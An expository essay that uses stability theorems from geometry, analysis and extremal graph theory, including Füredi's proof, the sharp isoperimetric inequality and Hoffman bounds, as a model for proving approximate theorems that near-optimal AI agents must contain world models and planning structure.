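# Stability theorems as a model for approximate theorems about agent structure

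## What an approximate agent structure theorem would say

A stability theorem is a mathematical result that anything nearly optimal must closely resemble something optimal. Geometers, analysts and graph theorists have proved many. People who study artificial agents would like to prove a similar theorem, that a system which pursues its goals almost as well as possible must have, at least approximately, the inner workings of an agent, with some model of the world and some way of planning with it. Nobody has proved this in general, but there are partial results, and the existing stability theorems give a fair idea of what a full theorem would have to look like.

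### A rectangle that is almost a square

A rectangle with perimeter 4 has sides 1 + t and 1 − t, where 0 ≤ t < 1, and area 1 − t². The area is largest when t = 0, so the square with side 1 has a larger area than any other rectangle with that perimeter. A theorem that identifies exactly which objects reach the optimum of some quantity is an *exact characterization*, and those objects (here only the square) are *extremal*.

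Suppose someone measures the area and finds 0.99. The exact characterization implies only that the rectangle isn't a square. But by the formula for the area, if the area is 1 − ε, then t² = ε, so each side differs from 1 by exactly √ε. Here the sides are 1.1 and 0.9, so no long thin rectangle with this perimeter can have an area of 0.99.

The shortfall ε is the *deficit*. The *distance* measures how far an object is from the nearest extremal one, and here t will do. A *stability theorem* bounds the distance by some function of the deficit that goes to zero as the deficit does. Many of them have the form

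distance ≤ C · deficit^α

where C and α are positive constants. For the rectangle, C = 1 and α = 1/2. The exponent sets the *rate*, meaning how fast the bound on the distance shrinks as the deficit shrinks. A square-root rate is rather stingy: to know the sides ten times more precisely, one needs a deficit a hundred times smaller.

The square root comes from the flatness of a smooth peak. Near the top, the loss grows with the square of the distance from it, so the distance grows with the square root of the loss. The same rate holds in a much harder problem. Among all solid bodies of a given volume, the ball has the least surface area, and a body with only slightly more must nearly coincide with a ball. According to *A strong form of the Quantitative Isoperimetric inequality* (2011), no better exponent is possible there. Some other problems have a linear rate (α = 1). In *Strong Forms of Stability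 from Flag Algebra Calculations*, Pikhurko, Sliačan and Tyros (2017) study graphs (networks of points and connections) that come close to maximizing some count of small patterns. In the problems they call perfectly stable, the share of connections one must add or delete to reach the ideal layout is at most a constant times the deficit.

Equivalently, an object at distance d from every extremal object must have a deficit of at least (d/C)^(1/α). Analysts often state stability inequalities this way. In *Stability in Gagliardo-Nirenberg-Sobolev inequalities* (2020), for instance, the aim is to bound the deficit from below by a distance to the set of optimal functions.

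### A robot with two options

A stability theorem for agents needs a deficit and a distance defined for agents. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a maintenance robot that faces a broken machine. The robot can try to repair the machine itself or go and alert an engineer, and it succeeds if it does either. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempted repair works with probability 0.8 and that the robot finds an engineer with probability 0.6.

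A *controlled Markov process* consists of the states (here, machine broken, machine fixed and engineer alerted), the actions, and the probabilities of moving between states under each action. It includes no reward, and somebody gives the robot its goal separately. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions, based on what it has observed and on its goal, if it has been given one.

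*Regret* is how far an agent falls short of the best achievable performance. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines it for this kind of choice between two actions. If the robot attempts the repair with probability q, its chance of success is V = 0.8q + 0.6(1 − q). The best possible value is V* = 0.8, and the regret is δ = 1 − V/V*. A robot that always goes for the engineer succeeds 60% of the time, so its regret is 25%. One that goes for the engineer with probability w has a regret of 0.25w.

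Solving the last formula for w gives w = 4δ, which is a tiny stability theorem. The deficit is the regret δ, the distance is the probability w of taking the wrong action, and the rate is linear with C = 4. This constant is the best success probability divided by the gap between the two options' success probabilities, 0.8/0.2. If the robot could find an engineer with probability 0.79 instead, the gap would be 0.01 and C would be 80. A robot that always took the worse option would then have a regret of only 1.25%.

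A *world model* is information that can be used to predict the consequences of actions in an environment. Richens and colleagues define it as any approximation to the transition probabilities whose error stays below some bound. A table with the entries 0.78 and 0.63 would be a world model of the robot's two actions with an error of at most 0.03. The robot need not contain such a table, because their theorem is about what an observer could work out from the policy.

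An observer can't learn much from a single choice. If the robot is optimal and attempts the repair, the observer learns only that repairing is at least as promising as fetching the engineer. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 would have led to the same choice. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much a whole policy reveals. Their observer knows nothing about the transition probabilities at first, so every possible environment is equally likely, and is then told which policy is optimal for one reward function. With n states and m actions, the observer learns exactly n log m bits. For three states and two actions that is 3 bits, which is not enough to give a full list of probabilities. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that performs well on many goals, so that an observer can learn the probabilities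 themselves from many choices.

### Behaviour and structure

A policy describes behaviour, but the question that motivates most of this work is about internal structure. The *agent structure problem* is whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. *Agent structure* here means an internal organization with a world model, goals, and a process that uses both to choose actions.

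The note *Behavior versus structure* illustrates the difference with arithmetic and sorting. The expressions x + x and 2x have the same value for every x but prescribe different operations. Given the same list, quicksort and bubblesort produce the same sorted list by different steps. A mathematical function is only a set of input-output pairs, and infinitely many algorithms compute any given computable function.

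A system's internal structure matters because testers see only some of the possible inputs. If two programs agreed on every possible input, it wouldn't matter for most practical purposes which one was running. But two systems can agree on every tested input and differ on the next one, and their structure determines how. In an unfamiliar situation, a system that has picked up a collection of habits may do something useless, while a system with a goal and a planner may go on pursuing the goal competently, which is much worse if the goal is a bad one.

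LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page dates the modern form of the question to 23 August 2019, when Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, asked on the forum whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant granted that neither term had a definition. Part of the task was to find definitions that make the claim both true and informative, since defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make it trivially true. Garrabrant also allowed the architecture to be outside the program, in the process that created it. For example, a wasp may follow a fixed routine without planning, and on this view the search that produced the routine happened in evolution.

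Two years later, John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) placed the question in a wider research programme. A *selection theorem* is any result about what kind of agent natural selection, machine learning or market competition will favour across a broad class of environments. A theorem about what optimal systems look like qualifies even if it doesn't mention selection, because selection pushes towards optima. Wentworth's existing examples included the coherence theorems, according to which any strategy that no other strategy dominates is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. "Equivalent" here means that the strategy matches the behaviour of a utility maximizer, which leaves open whether anything inside the system represents a utility.

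In 2022 Thomas Kwa wrote out the theorem that Wentworth seemed to be after and offered $5,000 for a precise statement with a proof. The premise was that a system steers distant parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states. The conclusion was that the system very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system's size or optimizing power grows. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth added that the steering has to be robust, and spelled out what would count as a solution. A search process is a part of the system that takes in a problem, from a fairly broad range of problems, and returns a plan. It interacts with the rest of the system only through that problem and plan. The world model has to be a separable part too. Wentworth gives "no credit" to theorems that establish only equivalent behaviour.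 He does allow some approximation. For example, a cosmic ray may occasionally flip a bit in the world model, provided that the leak carries practically no information.

One reader replied with a construction that suggests good performance alone may not force an agent to have separate parts for modelling and planning. It starts with an agent that gradually improves a world model, then gradually improves a plan using that model. It replaces this agent with a program that repeatedly samples a few candidate world models, scores each against the evidence, and adjusts its plan in the direction that would improve it according to each model, weighted by the scores. In the long run, this program should arrive at the same plan without ever storing a best world model. The reader suggested that the most computationally efficient version of the program might have to keep modelling and planning separate.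 A theorem based on that idea would need a premise about the program's computation or size as well as one about its performance.

Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, included such a premise, a cap on the length of a policy's description, mainly to exclude giant lookup tables. Altair wanted a function that takes a system's size, its running time and its shortfall from ideal performance, and returns the least agent structure the system can have. As the shortfall goes to zero, this minimum should ideally rise to the agent structure of a perfect agent. This is nearly the form of a stability theorem, but most of the quantities are still undefined, so Altair didn't even call it a conjecture and was open to a disproof. Altair's research group, Dovetail, is also open to one. It points out on its *Agent structure problem* page that a negative answer would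 mean that reliably capable systems without agent structure can exist, and that these might be safer to build.

### Why exact theorems are not enough

Exact theorems about agents assume that the agent is optimal. But as Richens and colleagues remark, real agents are rarely optimal, especially on long tasks in complicated environments. Engineers train a machine-learning system until it performs well enough, which leaves it a little short of the optimum. The premise of an exact theorem is false for such a system, so the theorem does not apply to it.

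Even if perfect performance requires some feature, nearly perfect performance may not require anything close to that feature. It does for the rectangle, but not for the robot whose two options succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.79, which can choose the worse option every time with a regret of only 1.25%. The result of Harwood and colleagues is similarly sensitive to weakening exact optimality. Their proof divides the space of possible environments into regions of equal volume, one for each policy, according to which policy is optimal there. If "optimal" is replaced with "within 1% of optimal", the regions overlap, and the proof can no longer use them to derive the count of n log m bits. Some weaker statement presumably still holds, but it needs its own proof.

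Kwa asked whether the selection theorems have approximate versions. Kwa hadn't seen anyone discuss them, thought they might be easy to prove, and proposed three candidates.

One example concerns Kelly betting, a rule for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet so that wealth grows fastest in the long run. Kwa proposes that an agent whose strategy differs from Kelly's by at least ε will almost surely fall behind a Kelly bettor, at some rate f(ε). This is the contrapositive form of a stability theorem, with a deficit that grows with the distance from Kelly's strategy.

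In the candidate theorem for expected utility, an agent that satisfies a weakened form of the usual axioms of rational preference should look likely under a model of noisy utility maximization, in which better options are more probable but not certain. The deficit here measures how badly the agent's preferences break the axioms, not how well the agent performs.

Kwa's remaining candidate starts from the good regulator theorem, which links optimal control of a system to having a model of it. The candidate is that an approximately optimal regulator should be equivalent to something that approximately models the variables in its environment. This is again a claim about equivalence, so even a proof of it would not address Wentworth's problem.

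Kwa hoped that such theorems would describe humans, companies, animals and machine-learning systems as they actually work. Approximate theorems exist for world models. Richens and colleagues bound the error of the model that an observer can extract from an imperfect agent. Nayebi proves "quantitative selection theorems", which assume low average regret rather than optimality. Neither result shows that an agent contains a search process.

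### Four choices

An approximate theorem about agents first has to define the deficit. Richens and colleagues require the regret to stay below δ on every goal in a class, while Nayebi averages it over a family of tests. An agent that fails completely on one goal in a hundred and performs perfectly on the others has an average regret of 1% but a worst-case regret of 100%. Bounding the average is the weaker assumption and covers more real systems, but it permits an occasional severe failure, so the theorem's conclusion has to permit one too.

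The theorem must also specify a distance, because it can hold for one distance and fail for another. For example, a ball with a long, hair-thin spike has almost the same volume and surface area as the plain ball, so its deficit is tiny. This body is far from a ball if distance is measured by its farthest stray point, but close to one if distance is measured by the volume of the mismatch. Geometers had to adopt the second measure for bodies of arbitrary shape. For agents, the probability of a wrong action and the error in a transition probability are both workable distances, but there is no accepted measure of how far a system is from having a planner.

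A distance also has to ignore some differences. The rectangle's area doesn't depend on where the rectangle lies on the page or which pair of sides is longer, and the labels in an agent's memory are just as arbitrary. Nayebi shows that if two agents' memories hold nothing superfluous and their regret vanishes, the agents must end up drawing the same decision-relevant distinctions, up to a reversible recoding. A theorem that ignores everything except inputs and outputs can't establish anything about agent structure. But some internal differences have to be ignored, because quicksort and bubblesort produce the same outputs by different steps and would refute a theorem that ignored nothing.

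The last part to specify is the rate, including the constant. Some proofs show only that the distance tends to zero with the deficit, not how fast. *The sharp Sobolev inequality and its stability* (2023) gets a result of this kind from a compactness argument, but needs further work to find the explicit power of the distance. Even then, a proof may show that some constant C exists without giving its value, which is little help in assessing a particular system. If tests show that a system's regret is at most 5%, a square-root bound with C = 1 allows a distance of up to 0.22, and a linear bound with C = 4 allows up to 0.2. With C = 80, the constant for the robot whose options are nearly tied, the linear bound is 4, which rules out nothing because the distance in that example is a probability.

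## How exact theorems become stability theorems

A stability theorem usually comes after the exact theorem it strengthens, sometimes by decades, and its proof is often the original proof with the slack in each step tracked more carefully. Mantel's theorem about graphs is the easiest example, because the whole argument takes only a few lines.

### Graphs without triangles

The points of a graph are its *vertices*, and the connections between them are its *edges*. Three vertices form a triangle if every two of them share an edge. According to Mantel's theorem of 1907, a graph with n vertices and no triangle has at most n²/4 edges. When n is even, only one graph reaches this number. Its vertices form two equal halves, and two vertices share an edge exactly when they lie in different halves. With 100 vertices, it has 50 × 50 = 2,500 edges. It has no triangle because at least two of any three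 vertices lie in the same half and so share no edge.

In 1941 Pál Turán extended the theorem to graphs in which no r + 1 vertices all have edges to one another. For a given number of vertices, the graph with the most edges, called the Turán graph, has r groups of vertices, as equal in size as possible, with an edge between every two vertices from different groups.

In the 1960s, Paul Erdős and Miklós Simonovits proved a stability version of Turán's theorem. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that the following holds for all large enough n. If a graph on n vertices obeys Turán's condition and has at most δn² fewer edges than the Turán graph, then it can be turned into the Turán graph by adding and deleting at most εn² edges. So a graph with an entirely different structure can't come close to the maximum number of edges. The theorem doesn't specify how δ depends on ε, so it gives no rate.

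*A proof of the stability of extremal graphs* (Füredi, 2015) gives a rate for stability, with a very short proof. A graph is *bipartite* if its vertices split into two groups with no edge inside either group. For triangles, Füredi's theorem states that a triangle-free graph on n vertices with n²/4 − t edges can be made bipartite by deleting at most t edges.

The proof starts with a vertex x of largest degree, where the degree of a vertex is the number of edges it has. Let A be the set of neighbours of x, and let B be the set of all other vertices, including x. The largest degree in the graph is then |A|, the number of vertices in A.

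No edge joins two vertices of A, because those two vertices and x would form a triangle. Every edge therefore has at least one end in B. The sum of the degrees of the vertices in B counts each edge between A and B once and each edge inside B twice, so it equals e(G) + e(B), where e(G) is the number of edges in the whole graph and e(B) is the number inside B.

Each of the |B| degrees in this sum is at most |A|, so the sum is at most |A||B|. Since |A| + |B| = n, that product is at most n²/4. Hence

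e(G) + e(B) ≤ |A||B| ≤ n²/4,

and so e(B) ≤ n²/4 − e(G). Deleting the edges inside B leaves a bipartite graph, which completes the proof.

For example, suppose a triangle-free graph has 100 vertices and 2,450 edges. The deficit is 50, so we can make the graph bipartite by deleting at most 50 edges, about 2% of the total.

This is really a proof of Mantel's theorem with its slack recorded. Anyone who wants only Mantel's theorem can drop e(B), which is never negative, and conclude that e(G) ≤ n²/4. Füredi keeps it. One can keep everything else that the exact proof discards too, and then the inequality becomes an equation:

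n²/4 − e(G) = e(B) + Σ (|A| − degree of v) + ((|A| − |B|)/2)²,

where the sum runs over the vertices v in B. The left side is the deficit. None of the terms on the right can be negative, so if the deficit is zero, all of them are zero and the graph is Mantel's. If the deficit is 50, none of them can exceed 50.

The last term is a square, so it controls the sizes of the groups only at a square-root rate. With a deficit of 50, |A| can be as large as 57. The graph with groups of 57 and 43 and every edge between them is bipartite and has 2,451 edges, a deficit of only 49. But turning it into the balanced Turán graph, which has two groups of 50, takes at least 651 changes (301 deletions and 350 additions). The deficit therefore bounds the distance to the nearest bipartite graph at a linear rate, but the distance to the balanced Turán graph only at a square-root rate.

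For larger r, Füredi repeats the step. After setting B aside, he chooses a vertex with the most neighbours inside A, sets aside the vertices of A that aren't its neighbours, and continues with the rest. The chosen vertices are all joined to one another, so the process stops within r rounds, and again at most t edges lie inside the groups. The bound holds for every n, r and t. The original theorem also covers other forbidden patterns, and for those Füredi must first use a much heavier tool, the Removal Lemma, to delete a small fraction of the edges. The result then holds only for very large graphs.

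Füredi's simple bound isn't the best possible. Korándi, Roberts and Scott (2020), in *Exact Stability for Turán's Theorem*, determined exactly which graphs near the maximum are farthest from splitting into r groups. For triangles, Erdős, Győri and Simonovits had already shown that the worst graphs are inflated pentagons, which are rings of five groups where every vertex has edges to all the vertices of the two neighbouring groups. With 100 vertices and 2,450 edges, the worst case has groups of 1, 2, 48, 47 and 2 vertices, in that order around the ring. Deleting the 2 edges between the single vertex and one of its neighbouring pairs makes this graph bipartite, so 2 deletions are enough for any triangle-free graph with that many vertices and edges, while Füredi's bound allows 50. In general, the number needed is at most a constant times t^(3/2)/n. By an earlier theorem of Brouwer's, a triangle-free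 graph with 100 vertices and at least 2,452 edges is already bipartite, even though its deficit may be as large as 48.

Graph theorists use stability to find extremal graphs as well as to describe near-extremal ones. *Stability of the potential function* (2018) describes a method in which one first shows that every extremal graph must be close to a conjectured structure, then uses that closeness to rule out any remaining difference. *The exact Turán number of the even wheel $W_{2k+2}$ among non-$3$-partite graphs* (2026) is a recent example that relies on the Erdős–Simonovits theorem. The method suits problems in which all the near-extremal graphs resemble one pattern. Some problems about hypergraphs, whose edges can join three or more vertices, don't have this property.

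### Shapes that are nearly balls

The isoperimetric inequality, which says that a ball has the least surface area for its volume, is far older than Mantel's theorem, but its sharp stability version is from 2008. To state it, take a shape E and a ball B with the same volume. The deficit is the relative excess of surface area,

D(E) = (area of E's surface − area of B's surface) / (area of B's surface).

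In the plane, perimeter replaces surface area. The distance is the volume of E outside the ball plus the volume of the ball outside E, divided by the volume of E, with the ball placed where it makes this total smallest. This distance is called the *Fraenkel asymmetry* α(E), and it is 0 for a ball and always less than 2. Moving or rescaling E changes neither quantity.

Fusco, Maggi and Pratelli (2008), in *The sharp quantitative isoperimetric inequality*, proved that

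D(E) ≥ c · α(E)²,

where c > 0 depends only on the dimension. Hall had earlier proved the inequality with exponent 4 and conjectured that 2 was correct. The improvement is large. If the deficit is one in ten thousand, exponent 4 allows an asymmetry of 0.1 times some constant, and exponent 2 allows 0.01 times another.

Slightly stretched discs show that the exponent can't be any lower. Take an ellipse with half-axes e^ε and e^(−ε), which has the same area as a disc of radius 1. For small ε its deficit is about ¾ε² and its asymmetry is about 4ε/π. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore cuts the deficit from 0.75% to 0.0075%, but the asymmetry only from 12.7% to 1.27%. As the ellipse gets rounder, the deficit divided by the square of the asymmetry stays near 0.463, but the deficit divided by any lower power of the asymmetry goes to zero, so no inequality with a lower exponent can hold. Long thin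 ellipses can't show this because their deficit is large. *The fractional Faber–Krahn inequality in sharp quantitative form* (2026) uses the same stretching, in any dimension, to show that exponent 2 is optimal for a related inequality about eigenvalues.

In the plane, ellipses are almost the worst case for the quantitative isoperimetric inequality. *A Selection Principle for the Sharp Quantitative Isoperimetric Inequality* (Cicalese and Leonardi, 2010) proved that the best constant as the asymmetry goes to zero is π/(8(4 − π)), or about 0.457, as Hall had conjectured.

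The isoperimetric inequality follows from the more general Brunn–Minkowski inequality. The average of two shapes A and B is the set of all points halfway between a point of A and a point of B. If A and B have equal volume, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality implies that their average has at least that volume. Apart from sets of zero volume, equality requires A and B to be copies of the same convex shape (one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points).

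Suppose instead that the average exceeds the volume of A by a small fraction δ. In *Sharp quantitative stability of the Brunn-Minkowski inequality*, Figalli, van Hintum and Tiba (2023) proved that each shape then fills all but a fraction proportional to δ of its convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing it, and that after a suitable shift the two shapes differ by a fraction at most proportional to √δ. Triangle-free graphs have the same two rates. The distance from being convex, like the distance from being bipartite, grows linearly, while the difference between the two shapes, like the difference in size between the two groups, grows as a square root.

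Rectangles show why the square root is necessary. Let A be 1.1 wide and 1 high, and let B be 1 wide and 1.1 high. Their average is a square with side 1.05 and area 1.1025, only 0.23% more than the area of A. But the mismatch between A and B is at least 18% of the area of either, however they are shifted.

### Recording the slack

Füredi's method also works on the isoperimetric inequality if it starts from a suitable proof of the exact theorem. Figalli's *Stability in geometric & functional inequalities* explains how to apply it to a proof that goes back to Mikhail Gromov.

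If a shape E has the same volume as the unit ball in n dimensions, a volume-preserving map T can move its points onto the ball. One can choose T so that, near each point, it only stretches or squeezes along n perpendicular directions. Because T preserves volume, the n stretching factors multiply to 1, so by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means they add up to at least n. Integrating their sum over E therefore gives at least n times the volume of the ball, which equals the ball's surface area. By the divergence theorem, the same integral is the net flow of T out through the surface of E. Since T(x) lies in the unit ball, its length is at most 1, and the flow is at most the surface area of E. The surface area of E is therefore at least that of the ball.

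If E has only slightly more surface area than the ball, then the inequality between the means must be nearly an equality at most points, so the stretching factors are nearly all close to 1. The map is then close to a shift, and E is close to a ball. The square root comes from the inequality between the means, because two factors e^ε and e^(−ε) add up to only about ε² more than 2.

The hard step is showing that if T stretches E only a little, it also displaces E only a little. If E has a narrow neck, T could shift the parts on either side by different amounts with hardly any stretching. The stability proof avoids this problem by removing a small bad piece of E and working with the rest.

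This method needs an exact proof that consists of inequalities whose slack means something. A proof that merely shows how to improve any non-optimal object, without estimating the improvement, leaves nothing to record. When the method works it gives a rate and usually an explicit constant, but the losses from each step accumulate. Figalli's bound is α ≤ C√D with

C = 181n⁷ / (2 − 2^((n−1)/n))^(3/2).

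In the plane, C is about 52,000. The asymmetry is always below 2, so the bound is uninformative unless the deficit is below about 1.5 parts in a billion. For nearly round shapes in the plane, the true constant is about 1.5. However, Figalli's bound holds with the same C for a family of perimeters that weight directions differently, as the surface energy of a crystal does.

### Compactness

If the objects in an exact theorem belong to a compact space, we can get some stability from the theorem without looking at its proof. Suppose stability fails. Then for some distance d > 0 there is a sequence of objects whose deficits go to zero, although each is at least d away from every extremal object. By compactness, some subsequence converges. Its limit has zero deficit and is still at least d from every extremal object, which contradicts the exact theorem.

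The argument needs compactness, and it needs the deficit and the distance to behave well in the limit, neither of which is automatic. The shapes in a sequence can split into two pieces that move infinitely far apart, and then the sequence has no limit shape. To exclude this, geometers have to show separately that splitting increases surface area. For graphs, even defining a limit takes some work, since the number of vertices grows. *An Analytic Approach to Stability* (2008) defines suitable limits and uses them to give a new proof of the Erdős–Simonovits theorem.

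A proof by contradiction shows that for every tolerated distance, a small enough deficit keeps the distance within that tolerance. It gives no rate or constant, because it doesn't require calculating how small the deficit must be.

As Figalli and colleagues recount, Christ proved the first stability result for Brunn–Minkowski with arbitrary shapes. It also had no rate, showing only that the distance goes to zero with the deficit. Figalli and Jerison then found a bound that is a power of δ, but its exponent shrinks extremely fast as the dimension grows. The exponent ½ came only with the 2023 theorem.

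### Expansion near the optimum

Near a smooth peak, the loss is roughly quadratic, and one can often compute the quadratic part. Fuglede did this for shapes close to a ball. In the plane, if the boundary lies at distance 1 + u(θ) from the centre in direction θ and the area is kept fixed, then to second order the deficit is half the average of (u′)² − u² around the circle.

Now let u(θ) = a·cos(kθ), which gives the boundary k equally spaced bumps of height a. The deficit becomes (k² − 1)a²/4. For k = 1 it is zero, but to first order such a boundary is only the original circle shifted sideways, and the asymmetry ignores shifts. For k = 2 the shape is nearly an ellipse, and the deficit is ¾a², as above. Higher values of k cost more. Every genuine deformation is a combination of bumps with k ≥ 2, so its deficit is at least ¾ of the corresponding squared size. Analysts call this a spectral gap.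 (A similar decomposition, into Fourier coefficients of yes-or-no functions, is behind stability theorems for voting rules.)

An expansion of this kind gives the correct exponent and often a very good constant, provided the second-order term is strictly positive in every direction that can matter. If the term vanishes in one of those directions, the peak is flatter there and the rate is worse than a square root.

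Its main limitation is that it works only very near the optimum. Fuglede's calculation requires the boundary to be a slightly wavy sphere with small slopes. A ball with a hair-thin spike has a tiny asymmetry but does not meet this condition. Cicalese and Leonardi get around this by considering the shapes for which D/α² is as small as possible in the limit of small asymmetry. They show that these shapes can be chosen to be almost perfect minimizers of perimeter. By known regularity theorems, such shapes have smooth boundaries that approach a sphere, so Fuglede's estimate applies to them. Other shapes cannot have a smaller D/α² in this limit, so the same lower bound holds for them too.

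A compactness argument usually covers shapes that are not close to a ball. It shows that if the asymmetry α is at least some α₀ > 0, the deficit D is at least some δ₀ > 0. Since α is below 2, D/α² is at least δ₀/4. Combining this with the bound for shapes near the ball gives the theorem for all shapes. But the compactness argument gives no value for δ₀, so the proof gives no value for the final constant, even when the constant near the ball is exact.

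Removing the last use of compactness can take a long time. The Sobolev inequality bounds the size of a function on n-dimensional space by the size of its gradient, and its extremal functions are single smooth bumps. Bianchi and Egnell proved stability for the standard version, which uses the square of the gradient to measure its size. Their proof combined an expansion with compactness, so it gave no explicit constant. *Sharp stability for Sobolev and log-Sobolev inequalities, with optimal dimensional dependence* (2022) finally gave one, which shrinks like 1/n.

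Zhou and Zou (2026), in *Gradient stability for the Sobolev inequality with optimal dimensional dependence*, extended this to gradients measured by their p-th powers, for any fixed p > 1. They proved that the deficit is at least C times the distance to the power max(2, p), where the best C lies between two positive multiples of 1/n. The exponent was already known to be optimal, so for p = 4 the deficit bounds the distance only through its fourth root. Because of the factor 1/n, for p = 2 the bound allows ten times the distance for the same deficit when the dimension is a hundred times larger. To avoid a compactness argument, they move a function gradually towards a bump, keeping its total gradient energy fixed, until it enters the region where an expansion applies.

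### Power rates from the Łojasiewicz inequality

Sometimes the loss has no useful quadratic part, but the problem involves only finitely many numbers, and polynomials relate them. The Łojasiewicz inequality then guarantees a rate. *On the Effective Putinar's Positivstellensatz and Moment Approximation* (2021) sets out the version with two functions. Let f and g be continuous functions on a closed and bounded set, and suppose that polynomial equations and inequalities can define the set and both functions. Suppose also that g is zero wherever f is zero. Then there are constants C and L such that

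|g|^L ≤ C · |f|

throughout the set.

If f is a deficit and g is a distance, the hypothesis is an exact theorem and the conclusion is a stability theorem with a power rate. Getting from one to the other doesn't require examining the proof of the exact theorem.

This applies directly to an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps in a finite environment, because its chance of success is a polynomial in the probabilities with which it chooses each action after each possible history. So any exact theorem that zero regret implies zero distance has an approximate version, as long as the distance is also a continuous function of the right kind. But C and L may depend on the environment, and the inequality alone doesn't give their values.

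They can also be very bad. Consider ten numbers that satisfy x₁² = 0, x₂² = x₁, x₃² = x₂ and so on up to x₁₀² = x₉. The only solution is that all ten are zero. Now set x₁₀ = 0.9 and choose the others to satisfy every equation except x₁² = 0. Then x₁² is 0.9 to the power 1,024, or about 10⁻⁴⁷, yet the point is at least 0.9 away from the solution. The exponent L therefore has to be at least 1,024. For n variables and polynomials of degree d, *Improved effective Łojasiewicz inequality and applications* (2022) shows by an example that no general upper limit on the exponent can be better than dⁿ. A guarantee of this sort establishes that a stability theorem exists, but for a system with many parameters it may not give a useful bound.

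### Proportional rates in linear programs

The best case is a linear program, in which both the constraints and the quantity to maximize are linear. The allowed points form a polyhedron, which has flat faces and sharp corners. The value falls at a steady rate as a point moves away from the optimal corner or face, whereas near a smooth peak it barely drops at first. The distance from the optimum is therefore proportional to the loss.

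Alan Hoffman proved the general fact behind this in 1952. Let Ax ≤ b be a system of linear inequalities with at least one solution. For any point x, let the residual be the size of the amounts by which x violates the inequalities. Then

distance from x to the nearest solution ≤ H · residual,

where, as *Equivalence and invariance of the chi and Hoffman constants of a matrix* (2019) puts the result, H depends only on the matrix A, not on b or x. To apply this to a linear program, add one more inequality, which requires the value to be at least the optimum V*. The solutions are now exactly the optimal points. An allowed point with value V violates only the new inequality, by V* − V, so its distance from the optimal set is at most H(V* − V).

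The repair robot's choice is a linear program with one variable, the probability w of taking the wrong action. The robot loses 0.2w in success probability, so w is 5 times the loss. The regret δ is the loss divided by the best value, 0.8, so w = 4δ, as before.

Finding the best policy for a fixed reward in a finite controlled Markov process is also a linear program, whose variables are how often the agent is in each state and takes each action there. The frequencies for any policy therefore differ from those of some optimal policy by at most a constant times the policy's shortfall in reward. This theorem concerns only the agent's behaviour.

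Unlike most of the constants above, a Hoffman constant exists for every such system. *Radial-type error bounds for semidefinite feasibility problems without strict feasibility* (2026) gives a formula for the constant H but notes that computing its exact value is usually very difficult. H can also be very large. *New characterizations of Hoffman constants for systems of linear constraints* (2019) connects 1/H to the distance to ill-posedness, which is the smallest change in the coefficients that would make the problem degenerate. For the robot whose options succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.79, the constant is 100 instead of 5, because a change of 0.01 would make the options tie and every policy optimal.

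## When near-optimal objects are far from the optimal ones

An exact theorem can be true while the corresponding stability theorem is false, or true only with a useless constant. Mathematicians usually respond by weakening the conclusion, adding an assumption or changing how distance is measured. Researchers proving theorems about agents can do the same, though the weaker conclusion isn't always of interest.

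### Several best structures

In Mantel's theorem, a single graph has the most edges. The problem becomes much harder with a small change, which is to replace edges between two vertices with triples of vertices. A collection of such triples is the simplest kind of hypergraph. Four vertices form a tetrahedron if all four triples among them are in the collection. In 1941 Turán asked how many triples a collection can have without containing a tetrahedron.

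Turán's own candidate divides the vertices into three equal groups, arranged in a circle. It contains every triple with one vertex in each group, and every triple with two vertices in one group and one in the next group around the circle. For large n, these are 2/9 and 1/3 of all triples, or 5/9 in total. Turán conjectured that no larger share is possible, and the problem is still open. *A New Upper Bound for the Turán Density of the Tetrahedron* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the largest possible share is below 0.557789, compared with about 0.555556 for Turán's candidate.

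Many other constructions do exactly as well as Turán's. Liu and Mubayi (2019), in *A hypergraph Turán problem with no stability*, suggest that this is partly why the problem is so hard. They use Kostochka's family of constructions, which has one adjustable number m. Each construction splits each of the three groups into m vertices and n/3 − m vertices, and chooses the triples according to these smaller groups. Every value of m gives the same number of triples and no tetrahedron. Setting m = 0 gives Turán's construction.

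To show that these systems differ substantially, Liu and Mubayi count the sets of four vertices that contain exactly one of the chosen triples. There are m²(n − 3m)(n − 3m − 3)/6 such sets, which is zero for m = 0 and about n⁴/864 for m = n/6. Adding or deleting one triple affects only the n − 3 sets of four that contain it, so turning one system into the other takes at least about n³/864 changes. That is about 0.7% of all triples, and the percentage doesn't shrink as n grows. Using more values of m gives as many systems as we like, each differing from all the others by some fixed fraction of the triples. So if Turán's conjecture is true, no finite list of structures covers all the near-optimal systems.

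Every near-optimal system may still be close to *some* optimal one. But such a theorem is only as informative as our knowledge of the optimal systems, and here nobody can be sure that we have found them all. According to *On the Fon-der-Flaass Interpretation of Extremal Examples for Turan's (3,4)-problem* (2010), Kostochka's examples are, up to tiny variations, all the known ones.

Liu and Mubayi also built a problem that they could solve completely but that has no stability. They forbid a certain finite family of patterns and prove that the maximum is 2n³/27 triples. Two very different structures reach or nearly reach this maximum. One divides the vertices into six equal groups, selects 16 of the 20 possible sets of three groups, and contains every triple with one vertex from each group in a selected set. The other puts a third of the vertices in one group and the rest in a second, and contains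 every triple with one vertex in the first group and two in the second. With 60 vertices, the six-group structure has 16,000 triples, exactly the maximum, and the two-group structure has 15,600. The two-group structure falls short of the maximum by a fraction of 1.5/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

The structures themselves don't get any closer to each other. Any two vertices of the large group occur together in some triple. In the six-group structure, two vertices from the same group never occur together, so a set in which every two vertices do has at most six members. By Turán's theorem for graphs, turning one structure into the other therefore requires changing a fixed fraction of the triples.

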